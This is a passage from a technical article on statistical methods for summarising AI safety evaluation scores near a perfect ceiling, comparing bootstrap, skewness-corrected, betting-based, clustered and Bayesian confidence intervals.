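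As imperfect replies become rarer, lower quantiles also reach the ceiling, though later than the median. If 0.5% of a model's replies are imperfect, the 5th and 1st percentiles of its scores are both 1. For pass/fail scores, every quantile is either 0 or 1, so a quantile is less informative than the failure rate.

### Which summary for which safety question?

The median suits questions about a typical reply, and it also suits measurements that stop at a cap. Suppose red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards, count how many attempts each of 30 harmful requests takes and give up after 100. If eight requests never succeed, nobody can calculate the mean number of attempts. The interval for the median runs from the 10th to the 21st lowest count, and both are still known, so the cap doesn't affect it.

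To measure the total amount of harm, the evaluator needs the mean, but a good mean does not guarantee that bad replies are rare. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that the mean shortfall can be at most $\mu$ even when a share $\alpha$ of replies have shortfalls above a threshold $\tau$, provided that $\alpha\tau<\mu$. For instance, the mean score can be 0.98 even if 3.9% of replies score below 0.5.

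Their paper is about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which can weaken its safeguards. They allow at most 5% of the safety examples to get worse by more than a set amount, which limits the 95th percentile of the damage rather than the average. For a requirement like this, an evaluator can either fix the share of replies and report the quantile, or fix a cut-off and report the share of replies below it. Near the ceiling, fixing the cut-off is more practical, because the share below it still varies between models after the 5th percentile has reached 1, and the exact and Wilson intervals apply directly to that share.

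A quantile does not depend on how bad the replies beyond it are. If 4% of replies are harmful, the 5th percentile is the same whether those replies are slightly harmful or disastrous. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) therefore use the average harm over the worst 5% of prompts, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). They tested eleven models on 901 prompts about social harms and argue that average risk hides large differences in the tail. Their main results support this only weakly, because average risk and CVaR rank the models in the same order except for one adjacent pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher average risk than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78).

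A median or a 95th percentile can be converted back from a log scale exactly, but CVaR can't because it is an average. Abhishek and colleagues calculate CVaR on a log scale and get 1.689 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Converting that back to their original harm scale, which runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.815, but the CVaR calculated directly on that scale is 0.772.

The Python package evalstats, which compares models and prompts, reports the mean, the median, several percentiles and a CVaR for the worst 10%. Its documentation lists confidence intervals for the means and medians, but puts the tail figures, which are based on the fewest replies, among the descriptive statistics.

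No summary of an ordinary benchmark is enough for the rarest harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that even rare harmful outputs will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in ten million means about 100 daily failures, and ruling out that rate by sorting scores would take about 30 million items. The paper's method instead alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often. It samples from this version and reweights the results to estimate how likely the original model is to respond harmfully to a particular prompt.

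## Can skewness be corrected without choosing a transform?

The ends of an average-first interval depend on the transform, as the log and square-root intervals for the graded set of twenty scores showed. Other methods estimate the skewness from the scores and adjust the interval directly, so the evaluator does not have to choose a transform.

### Johnson's and Hall's corrections

In 1978 Johnson proposed a correction to the studentised mean $t=(\bar s-\mu)/\mathrm{SE}$. Hesterberg gives it as

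$$t_1=t+\kappa\,(2t^2+1),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\hat\gamma}{6\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the skewness of the observed scores. The added term cancels the main skewness term in the Edgeworth expansion of $t$, so $t_1$ follows the normal curve more closely. Hesterberg turns the correction into a simple interval:

$$\bar s+\mathrm{SE}\,\big(\kappa(2z^2+1)\pm z\big).$$

He uses the t value for $z$, but 1.96 is close enough for an illustration. The graded set has a skewness of −3.8, so $\kappa$ is −0.142 and both ends move down by 1.23 standard errors. The corrected interval runs from 0.829 to 0.977, compared with 0.876 to 1.024 for the standard interval.

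Johnson's statistic has a flaw in small, very skewed samples. With $\kappa=-0.142$, it rises with $t$ to a maximum of 0.74 at $t=1.76$, then falls. A candidate mean of 0.75 gives $t=5.3$ but $t_1=-2.8$, so the test rejects 0.75 for being too high, even though the sample mean is 0.95. Hesterberg recommends flattening the curve beyond its turning point, which here raises the upper end of the interval from 0.977 to 0.978.

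Peter Hall solved the problem in 1992 by adding a cubic term:

$$h(t)=t+\kappa(2t^2+1)+\tfrac43\kappa^2t^3=\frac{(1+2\kappa t)^3-1}{6\kappa}+\kappa .$$

The right-hand form contains a perfect cube, so $h$ never turns back. It is also easy to invert with a cube root:

$$h^{-1}(y)=\frac{\sqrt[3]{1+6\kappa(y-\kappa)}-1}{2\kappa}.$$

The interval runs from $\bar s-\mathrm{SE}\,h^{-1}(1.96)$ to $\bar s-\mathrm{SE}\,h^{-1}(-1.96)$. For the graded set this is 0.694 to 0.999.

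Hall's lower end is more than 13 points below Johnson's, although the two corrections differ only by a term that becomes negligible in large tests. With 2,000 scores in the same proportions, both lower ends are 0.942. With only twenty scores, almost all of the estimated skewness comes from the single score of 0.25, so neither lower end is very reliable.

### Percentile intervals

A bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The percentile interval, the version described earlier, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled means $\bar s^*$. For the graded set, an exact calculation over all possible resamples gives 0.869 to 1.000. The interval stays within the scale and extends further down than up, but not far enough. According to Hesterberg, its ends are approximately

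$$\bar s+\mathrm{SE}\,\big(\kappa(z^2-1)\pm z\big).$$

At $z=1.96$, the factor $z^2-1$ is 2.84 and the factor $2z^2+1$ in the full correction is 8.68, so the percentile interval makes about a third of the necessary adjustment.

Hesterberg shows how far a good interval has to reach towards the long tail. His example is an estimate whose sampling distribution is right-skewed, with a skewness of 2/3. A correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors to the left of the estimate and 2.75 to the right. The percentile interval extends 1.43 to the left and 1.81 to the right, and the normal interval extends 1.64 on each side.

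### The BCa interval

Bradley Efron's "bias-corrected and accelerated" interval of 1987, BCa for short, is the closest bootstrap relative of a back-transformed interval. It assumes that some increasing function $\phi$ exists for which

$$\phi(\bar s)\sim\mathcal N\big(\phi(\mu)-z_0\sigma_\phi,\;\sigma_\phi^2\big),\qquad \sigma_\phi=1+a\,\phi(\mu).$$

On the transformed scale, the estimate is normally distributed with a bias of $z_0$ standard deviations, and its standard deviation changes linearly with the true value. An evaluator who knew $\phi$ could build the interval on that scale and convert it back.

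BCa gets the same result without knowing $\phi$. Because percentiles convert back exactly, $\phi$ cancels, and the evaluator only has to work out which percentiles of the resampled means to read off. Instead of the percentile that belongs to $z=\pm1.96$, BCa uses

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right).$$

Both constants are calculated from the data. The bias constant $z_0$ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means below $\bar s$. The acceleration $a$ is calculated from the means obtained by leaving out each score in turn, using a formula in Owen (2025), *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. For a mean, that formula reduces to $\hat\gamma/(6\sqrt n)$, which is the same as Johnson's $\kappa$.

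In the graded set, 38.6% of resampled means are below 0.95, so $z_0=-0.29$, and $a=-0.142$. BCa replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.016th and 85.5th. The upper end falls to 0.988 and the lower end to between 0.76 and 0.77. Only about one resample in 6,000 is that low, so with 2,000 resamples, a common choice, the lower end would be roughly the lowest mean that happened to be drawn.

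A BCa interval also cannot extend below the lowest observed score, because no resampled mean can fall below it. If a model's worst reply in the test scored 0.875, both the BCa and percentile intervals exclude any mean below 0.875.

### The bootstrap-t interval

The bootstrap-t method estimates the distribution of the studentised mean. Each resample gives

$$t^*=\frac{\bar s^*-\bar s}{\mathrm{SE}^*},$$

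with a standard error calculated from that resample. The interval then uses the percentiles of $t^*$ in place of ±1.96. The upper percentile sets the lower end and vice versa:

$$\bar s-t^*_{0.975}\,\mathrm{SE}\quad\text{to}\quad \bar s-t^*_{0.025}\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

For Hesterberg's 1,664 telephone repair times, the bootstrap-t interval extends 0.646 hours below the mean and 0.762 above it. The skewness-adjusted formula gives 0.648 and 0.765, so the two methods agree closely in this large sample.

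Near the ceiling, however, the bootstrap-t interval can be infinitely wide. A resample that contains only perfect scores has a standard error of zero and a mean above $\bar s$, so its $t^*$ is infinite. For the graded set, $0.85^{20}$, or 3.9%, of resamples contain only perfect scores. That is more than 2.5%, so $t^*_{0.975}$ is infinite and the interval has no lower end. The same thing happens in any test of 20 or more prompts with one, two or three imperfect scores. With four, fewer than 2% of resamples contain only perfect scores, so the lower end is finite.

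Owen found this problem in count data with many ties. With Poisson counts of mean 1, at least one of 10,000 samples of 19 gave an infinite interval. Instead of drawing some scores several times and others not at all, he gives every score a random positive weight. He draws the weights from a beta distribution and multiplies them by 4, which gives weights with mean, variance and skewness all equal to 1. Every score therefore stays in the sample, and the interval is finite.

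If all the observed scores are equal, the other bootstraps collapse like the percentile interval, because even weighted resamples have no spread. The acceleration in BCa and $t^*$ both become zero divided by zero, and Owen sets the interval to a single point by convention. With 100 pass/fail scores and a true pass rate of 0.99, this limits the coverage of all these methods to at most 63.4%.

### Coverage for skewed data

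Owen drew 10,000 samples of ten from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a skewness of 2. Each bootstrap used 2,000 resamples.

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap t | 94.2% | 1.87 |
| Bootstrap t, beta weights | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |

BCa does worse than the plain t interval it is supposed to improve on. BCa and bootstrap t are both "second-order accurate", meaning that the miss rate on each side approaches 2.5% at the rate $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, but this only describes large samples. Owen tested samples of 2 to 20 from seven distributions, and BCa intervals covered the true mean too rarely in all of them. He rules out BCa for means of small samples.

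*Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a framework for large-scale language model evaluation, offers BCa on the grounds that it has better coverage than the percentile interval, especially for skewed data. That comparison is reasonable, but it does not show that BCa is adequate for a test with 20 prompts.

Larger samples favour the methods that correct for skewness. Hesterberg calculated how many exponential observations each method needs to bring the miss rate on each side to between 2.25% and 2.75%:

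| Method | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap t | 101 |
| Skewness-adjusted t | 220 |
| Percentile | 2,383 |
| Student's t | 4,815 |

The percentile interval is better than Student's t only with about 35 or more observations, because it is too narrow in smaller samples. Its mirror image, the reverse percentile interval, extends further in the wrong direction and needs more than 8,000 observations.

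When skewness is more extreme, all the standard versions of the bootstrap have coverage that is too low in small samples. In an earlier comparison by Owen, none of the bootstraps got much above 90% coverage with 20 observations from a lognormal distribution with a skewness of 6.2.

The ranking of methods also changes when the data are symmetric. Owen describes a study of 2,400 numerical integration tasks, which counted a method as failing a task if its 95% interval covered the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 tasks, bootstrap t failed 81 and Student's t failed 3. Numerical integration estimates are nearly symmetric with heavy tails, which suits Student's t. Safety scores near the ceiling are highly skewed, so results like these are weak evidence about which method suits them.

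Owen adds that statisticians have no agreed way to weigh coverage against width. The interval score, a common compromise, is the interval's width plus a penalty for each miss. In the exponential example, a weighted bootstrap with only 89% coverage had the best interval score.

### The smoothed bootstrap and evalstats

A smoothed bootstrap adds a little random noise to every resampled score, as if the observed scores were samples from a continuous distribution. Hesterberg suggests normal noise with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. This compensates for ordinary resampled means varying slightly too little.

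Version 0.2.0 of evalstats used this method by default to compare prompts or models on scores other than pass/fail. According to its documentation, the method did better than the percentile, BCa and Bayesian bootstraps in simulations with small samples of evaluation data. The Bayesian bootstrap uses random weights from an exponential distribution.

The project has since changed its advice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes a larger set of simulations:

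- The scores were pass/fail, continuous between 0 and 1, or ratings from 1 to 5.
- Some came from artificial distributions, including difficult ones with many zeros. Others were random subsets of real benchmark results.
- The recommendations cover 15 to 100 items, and each comparison of intervals for a single mean used 2,000 repeats.
- Arawjo compared coverage, width, the interval score and run time, and added the worst coverage in any scenario because the interval score can hide a bad case.

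Nearly all the bootstrap intervals contained the true value too rarely. Only the smoothed bootstrap reached 95% coverage on continuous scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew. Arawjo now strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, consistent with the undercoverage that Bowyer and colleagues found. For means of graded scores, evalstats now uses "logit-t", a t interval on the logit scale, and keeps the smoothed bootstrap as a more conservative alternative.

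The amount of noise may explain why the smoothed intervals became too wide. Under Scott's rule, a common default, the noise has a standard deviation of $s\,n^{-1/5}$, which shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. For roughly symmetric data, the interval would be about 3% wider than a t interval with 15 items and 6% wider with 100.

At a hard ceiling, smoothing has another problem: half of the noisy copies of a perfect score are above 1. The evaluator can deal with them in several ways, none of them satisfactory. With Hesterberg's amount of noise, the graded set shows the differences:

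- Leaving the impossible scores in keeps the centre of the resampled means at 0.950, but the interval can extend past 1.
- Cutting them off at 1 lowers the centre to 0.937.
- Reflecting them, so that 1.02 becomes 0.98, lowers it to 0.924.

The last two shifts are about one third and two thirds of a standard error. They happen to make the interval more cautious, by an amount that depends on the noise. For data with a lower limit of zero, Hesterberg recommends taking logs, adding the noise and converting back. That fails for perfect scores because their shortfall is zero, which has no log. If every score is perfect, $s$ is zero, so there is no noise to add and the interval has zero width, like the others.

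### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

All the intervals so far are approximate, and a theorem by Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage from 1956 explains why better resampling cannot change that. As Owen describes it, the theorem applies to any collection of distributions that meets three conditions:

- Every distribution in it has a finite mean.
- Every real number is the mean of one of them.
- Any mixture of two of them also belongs to the collection.

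Suppose a method's interval contains the true mean with at least 95% probability for every distribution in such a collection. Then it also contains any other given number with at least 95% probability, so the method is valid but useless for locating the mean.

The proof uses a mixture in which one draw in 100,000 from any given distribution is replaced with a draw from a second distribution that has an enormous mean. A sample of 100 from the mixture has a 99.9% chance of containing nothing from the second distribution, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from the first. But the mixture's mean can be any number, because the second mean can be as large as necessary. An interval that covers the mixture's mean at its stated rate must therefore contain that number in samples from the first distribution at almost the same rate, and the difference shrinks to zero as the replacement becomes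 rarer.

The theorem does not apply to scores between 0 and 1 because they violate its second condition. Replacing one reply in 100,000 can change the mean score by at most 0.00001. Known limits on the scores therefore make a guarantee possible, and the remaining question is how wide the interval has to be.

### Guaranteed intervals for bounded scores

The simplest guaranteed interval comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For independent scores between 0 and 1, it is

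$$\bar s\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} .$$

With 100 prompts, the margin is ±0.136, whatever the scores are. Reducing it to one percentage point requires 18,445 prompts. The formula allows for the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1, but the real variance near the ceiling is far smaller.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the observed variance. In a version by Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, the two-sided 95% interval extends

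$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln 80}{n}}+\frac{7\ln 80}{3(n-1)}$$

on each side. The first term shrinks when the scores are close together. The second allows for variance that the sample missed, and with 100 prompts it is 0.103 even if every score is perfect.

Betting intervals, which Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas developed for bounded means, usually do better. To test a candidate mean $m$, the evaluator imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that scores will be higher than $m$. Each score $s_i$ multiplies the gambler's money by

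$$1+\lambda_i\,(s_i-m),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing $s_i$. It can be at most $1/m$, so the money never becomes negative. If $m$ is the true mean, the average multiplier is 1 and the game is fair. The chance that a fair game ever turns one dollar into 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The evaluator therefore rejects every $m$ at which the gambler reaches 40 dollars. A second gambler, who bets that scores will be lower, sets the upper end in the same way.

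After $n$ perfect scores, a gambler who always makes the largest bet has $m^{-n}$ dollars. This amount reaches 40 dollars when $m=0.025^{1/n}$, which is 0.964 for 100 prompts. This is also the lower limit of the two-sided exact interval for pass/fail scores. But a single score of 0 would leave this gambler with nothing and make the lower limit 0. A gambler who bets half the maximum keeps some money after a score of 0, but gets a lower limit of only 0.930 after 100 perfect scores. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's methods adjust the bets to the mean and variance of the earlier scores.

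The table gives the lower ends of nominal 95% intervals. In the mixed tests, as in the graded set, 85% of the scores are 1, 10% are 0.875 and 5% are 0.25.

| Method | 100 perfect scores | 100 mixed scores | 1,000 mixed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (no guarantee) | 1.000 | 0.918 | 0.940 |
| Betting, half the maximum | 0.930 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.897 | 0.798 | 0.924 |
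| Hoeffding | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.907 |

For 100 mixed scores, the empirical Bernstein interval is even wider than Hoeffding's, because its second term adds more width than the small variance removes. With 1,000 scores, the betting limit is within a percentage point of the standard one, and its coverage is guaranteed for every distribution of scores between 0 and 1. Owen leaves intervals with such guarantees out of his comparison because they are much wider than approximate ones, which is a good reason with 20 observations but a weaker one for a benchmark with 1,000 prompts.

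### CELEUS and repeated looks at the data

Betting intervals stay valid even if the evaluator keeps adding prompts, because the 2.5% limit is on the chance that the gambler ever reaches 40 dollars. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every reply and stop at any time.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses this property to make language model evaluation cheaper. It starts with a fixed pool of $N$ prompts and decides one at a time which to score. A cheap surrogate, such as a smaller model, predicts the loss on every prompt in advance. For a safety test, the loss could be the shortfall. At step $t$, the method estimates the pool's mean loss as

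$$\frac{\text{observed losses}+\text{predicted losses for the rest}}{N}+\frac{\ell_t-\tilde\ell_t}{N q_t},$$

where both sums in the first fraction refer to the situation before step $t$. The newly scored prompt has an actual loss of $\ell_t$ and a predicted loss of $\tilde\ell_t$, and $q_t$ was its probability of being chosen. Dividing by $q_t$ gives more weight to prompts that were unlikely to be chosen, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate is bad. The method can therefore concentrate on prompts where it expects the surrogate to be wrong. It then runs the two gamblers on the sequence of estimates.

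In the paper's experiments, CELEUS reached the target width with 54% to 62% fewer scored prompts than its competitors. Part of the saving came from surrogates with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which cut the number of scored prompts by 10% to 23% compared with a version without one. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the prompts into groups and calculates an interval from the same data it used to choose the groups. In a test designed to expose this weakness, Cer-Eval's miscoverage, the share of runs in which an interval misses the true value, could exceed the promised level, while CELEUS stayed within it at every step.

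The saving is less useful near the ceiling. The betting interval covers only the mean of the fixed pool, so CELEUS adds a Hoeffding margin, which depends on the pool's size, to extend it to all prompts of the same kind. If the evaluator allots 1 percentage point of the 5% error rate to this step, the margin is 5.1 points for a pool of 1,000 prompts and 1.6 points for 10,000. A model that averages 0.995 on the smaller pool could never get a lower limit above 0.944 for all such prompts, even if the evaluator scored the whole pool. An evaluator who draws prompts at random and applies a betting interval to them directly avoids this margin.

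### Rare zeros among near-perfect scores

Suppose 99% of a model's replies score either 0.99 or 1, equally often, and the remaining 1% score 0. The true mean is 0.985. With 100 prompts, 36.6% of samples contain no zeros. In those samples the mean is about 0.995 and the standard error is about 0.0005, so the true mean is about 20 standard errors below the sample mean.

The percentile and BCa intervals cannot reach the true mean, because the lowest observed score is 0.99. The standard, Johnson, Hall and bootstrap-t intervals could extend that far, but they multiply the observed standard error by only about 2. The sample has almost no skewness to correct, because all of the population's skewness comes from replies missing from the sample. These methods therefore have at most about 63% coverage. An average-first logit interval has the same weakness.

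As with the rule of three, a valid interval for graded scores has to allow for zeros that have not appeared. If slightly fewer than 2.95% of the replies were zeros, slightly more than 5% of samples would still contain none. If the interval excluded the true mean in all of those samples, its coverage would be below 95%. So in some samples without a zero, the interval has to extend down to about $0.995\times(1-0.0295)=0.966$.

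The betting interval with half the maximum bet extends down to 0.925 in such a sample, which is safe, but a limit based on the lowest score is much tighter. With 95% confidence, at most 2.95% of all replies score below the lowest of 100 independent scores. If the lowest is 0.99, the mean is therefore at least $0.99\times(1-0.0295)=0.961$, even if all the lower replies score 0. This limit needs no estimate of the spread, but a single 0 in the sample reduces it to 0. An evaluator who expects a few bad replies can use a higher-ranked score, such as the fifth lowest, as long as they choose the rank before seeing the results.

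## What changes when prompts are related or repeated?

Most of the intervals so far assume that the scores are independent. Safety tests often break this assumption because evaluators translate one prompt into several languages, sample several replies to the same prompt, or generate many conversations from one scenario. A model that mishandles a request in English is more likely to mishandle it in French, so the French reply adds less information than a reply to a new prompt.

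No transform corrects a standard error that is too small because it ignores related or repeated prompts. The delta method only rescales the standard error, so if the original standard error is half as large as it should be, the logit interval is also half as wide as it should be on the logit scale.

### Effective sample size

A cluster is a group of related items, such as the translations of one prompt. The intra-cluster correlation $\rho$ is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always equal.

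For pass/fail scores with an overall failure rate of $q$, if one reply fails, another reply from the same cluster fails with probability $q+\rho(1-q)$. Near the ceiling, $q is small, so this probability is close to $\rho$.

Suppose a test has $n$ scores in clusters of $m$, and each score has variance $\sigma^2$. The sum of one cluster's scores has a variance made up of $m$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the overall mean is therefore

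$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big).$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

For example, if 100 prompts are each given in seven languages and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is $1+6\times0.5=4$, so the 700 replies count as 175 independent ones. If none of them fails, the two-sided exact upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.1%.

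Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.001 almost doubles the variance. But this correction makes sense only if the subjects are treated as a sample of those the test might have included. An evaluator who cares about a fixed list of harm categories should not treat the categories as clusters.

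### Perfect scores and the unknown correlation

If every reply passes, the scores do not vary, and the evaluator cannot estimate a correlation from them. It has to come from an assumption or from other data. For 700 perfect replies to 100 prompts in seven languages, the choice has a large effect:

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0.5% |
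| 0.1 | 438 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 280 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 175 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.6% |

An earlier model that failed some of the same prompts is probably the best source for a correlation estimate, although the new model may fail in a different pattern.

These limits are cautious if the correlation is right. For rare failures, the probability that a prompt fails in at least one language is at least about $mq$ divided by the design effect, however the failures are spread. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability reaches that minimum if every prompt that fails at all fails in exactly four of the seven languages. If the failure rate instead varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, the same correlation gives a limit of 1.4% instead of 2.1%.

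The last row of the table needs no assumption about the correlation. The failure rate per reply cannot exceed the share of prompts that fail in at least one language, and if none of 100 prompts fails, the upper confidence limit for that share is 3.6%. An evaluator with no good source for the correlation should report this limit.

### The clustered standard error

When some replies fail, the evaluator can estimate the effect of clustering from the data. Miller recommends the clustered standard error,

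$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac1{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)},$$

where $s_{i,c}$ is score $i$ in cluster $c$ and SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over all pairs within each cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller gives three examples from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, it was 1.88. That ratio implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. These are capability tests,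 and refusals may be more or less consistent across languages than maths answers are.

In a simulation with 500 repeats, *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that intervals with a cluster-robust variance reached 95% coverage, while intervals that ignored the clusters fell short. Statistical models with a random effect for each cluster are an alternative, but they can fail without warning. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that when such a model is fitted to weakly clustered pass/fail data, it can estimate the variation between clusters as exactly zero, which gives the same results as ignoring the clusters. The paper's simulation therefore applies Miller's formula directly.

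### Logit, Wilson and exact intervals with clusters

For an average-first logit interval, the evaluator replaces the ordinary standard error with the clustered one:

$$\ln\frac{\bar s}{1-\bar s}\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}}{\bar s(1-\bar s)} .$$

Converting the ends back works as before, and the formula also applies to graded scores.

The Wilson and exact intervals have no place for a standard error, but they do contain $n$. Kott (2017), in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, replaces it with

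$$n^*=\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2},$$

which is the effective sample size estimated from the data. The number of passes becomes $n^*\hat p$, without rounding. Both parts of the fraction have to be positive, so this calculation fails after a perfect score.

Korn and Graubard proposed the exact version in 1998, in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*. They also multiply the effective sample size by

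$$\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2,$$

where $t_d$ is the 97.5% point of Student's t-distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. In a simple design, $d$ is the number of clusters minus one. The factor allows for the error in estimating a variance from few clusters. Some software for this interval goes back to the full $n$ when no positive cases appear, which after a perfect score would treat all 700 replies as independent.

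Suppose 14 of the 700 replies fail. One prompt fails in six languages, two prompts fail in three each, and two fail in one each. The pass rate is 0.98, with an ordinary standard error of 0.0053 and a clustered one of 0.0105, so the effective sample size is 178. The 95% intervals are:

| Method | Ignoring clusters | Allowing for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.970 to 0.990 | 0.959 to 1.001 |
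| Logit | 0.967 to 0.988 | 0.945 to 0.993 |
| Wilson | 0.967 to 0.988 | 0.947 to 0.993 |
| Exact | 0.967 to 0.989 | 0.947 to 0.995 |

The choice between logit, Wilson and exact intervals hardly matters here, but ignoring the clusters raises the lower end of the interval by about two points. Korn and Graubard's factor would reduce the effective sample size only from 178 to 174, because the correction is small with as many as 100 clusters.

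Kott proves that the clustered logit and Wilson intervals become equivalent as the effective sample size grows, provided the true rate stays away from 0 and 1. In practice, how closely they agree depends on $n^*\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is only 3.5 in this example. Kott prefers Wilson because earlier comparisons found the logit interval wider when the rate was near 0 or 1.

### Simulations from survey research

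Household surveys have the same problem, because people in one household or street tend to give similar answers. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested the standard interval and seven alternatives, using an effective sample size in each. They simulated populations of 10,000 people in four strata, which are parts of the population that the survey samples separately. They varied:

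- the cluster size (1, 3, 5 or 7)
- the sample size (30 to 280)
- the true rate (0.05, 0.10 or 0.30)
- the intra-cluster correlation (0.001, 0.10 or 0.25)
- the relation between each stratum's rate and its share of the sample (four patterns).

This gave 648 usable combinations, with 10,000 samples of each.

The standard interval performed badly even with the true effective sample size. The alternatives performed well with the true size, but when it was estimated from clustered samples, their coverage was too low in every case. Franco and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the error in estimating the effective sample size. This error is likely to be large near the ceiling. In the example with 14 failures, all the information about the correlation comes from five prompts.

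To remedy this, they assume a single correlation for the whole population, estimate it from all the clusters together, and put it into the design-effect formula. This gave slightly better coverage than a t correction similar to Korn and Graubard's, and both widened the intervals by about 7% on average. Kott, by contrast, advises users of the SAS statistics package to switch off an "ad-hoc" t adjustment to its Wilson interval. Undercoverage was the usual fault in the simulations, so leaving a correction on seems safer for a test with few clusters.

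Franco and colleagues found no clear winner among the alternatives, but they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior:

- The Jeffreys interval was close behind. It was often the shortest but sometimes had much lower coverage.
- The exact interval was usually the widest and the most cautious. With clusters of seven and a correlation of 0.25, even its coverage fell below 95%, by at most 1.5 points.
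- The Agresti-Coull interval tended to cover too often.
- The arcsine interval, with half a success and half a failure added, was somewhat erratic.
- The logit interval behaved much like Agresti-Coull but was extremely wide in some cases, mostly at a true rate of 0.05. The authors moved its results to a supplement.

For safety tests, this ranking has two weaknesses. The lowest rate tested was 0.05, which corresponds to a pass rate of only 0.95. The comparison also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which includes all samples with no positive cases. With 30 independent people and a rate of 0.05, about 21% of samples have no positive cases. The comparison therefore leaves out perfect scores, where the methods differ most. The pooled correlation is also biased. At a rate of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.25, it overstated the effective sample size by 16% to 33%, depending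 on the cluster size.

### The clustered experiment of Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues ran a similar test for language models, with 3 to 100 questions in clusters. They generated the data from this model:

$$d\sim\text{Gamma}(1,1),\quad \theta\sim\text{Beta}(1,1),\quad \theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta)\big),\quad y_{i,t}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the overall pass rate that the interval should contain, $\theta_t$ is the pass rate in cluster $t$, and $y_{i,t}$ is the score on one question. The number $d$ sets how similar the pass rates are across clusters. The correlation between scores in the same cluster is $1/(1+d)$, so a small $d$ means strong clustering.

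Their Bayesian method uses the same model. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the priors, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of passes in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$. It was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. Miller's clustered standard error did not correct the standard interval's coverage in small tests.

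The main result is limited evidence for the method, because a 95% credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to cover the true values 95% of the time on average when they come from the analyst's own priors. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with other distributions for $\theta$, including fixed values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, and coverage stayed close to ideal. This shows that the method does not depend much on the prior for the pass rate, at least for pass rates up to 0.95. But they drew $d$ from its own prior every time, so they did not test the effect of a wrong prior for the correlation.

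That prior matters a great deal after a perfect score. It puts half of its probability on correlations above 0.59. For 100 prompts in seven languages with no failures, the statistical model gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the failure rate. If translations of a prompt always passed or failed together, a language model with a failure rate just above 2.3% would get a perfect score in more than 9% of tests, and the interval would exclude the true rate each time. If the replies were independent, the limit would be about four times as high as necessary.

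The experiment also omitted a natural comparison, the survey versions of the Wilson and exact intervals. The versions it used assume independent questions, and Bowyer and colleagues write that they know of no readily available frequentist method for related ones.

### Repeated runs

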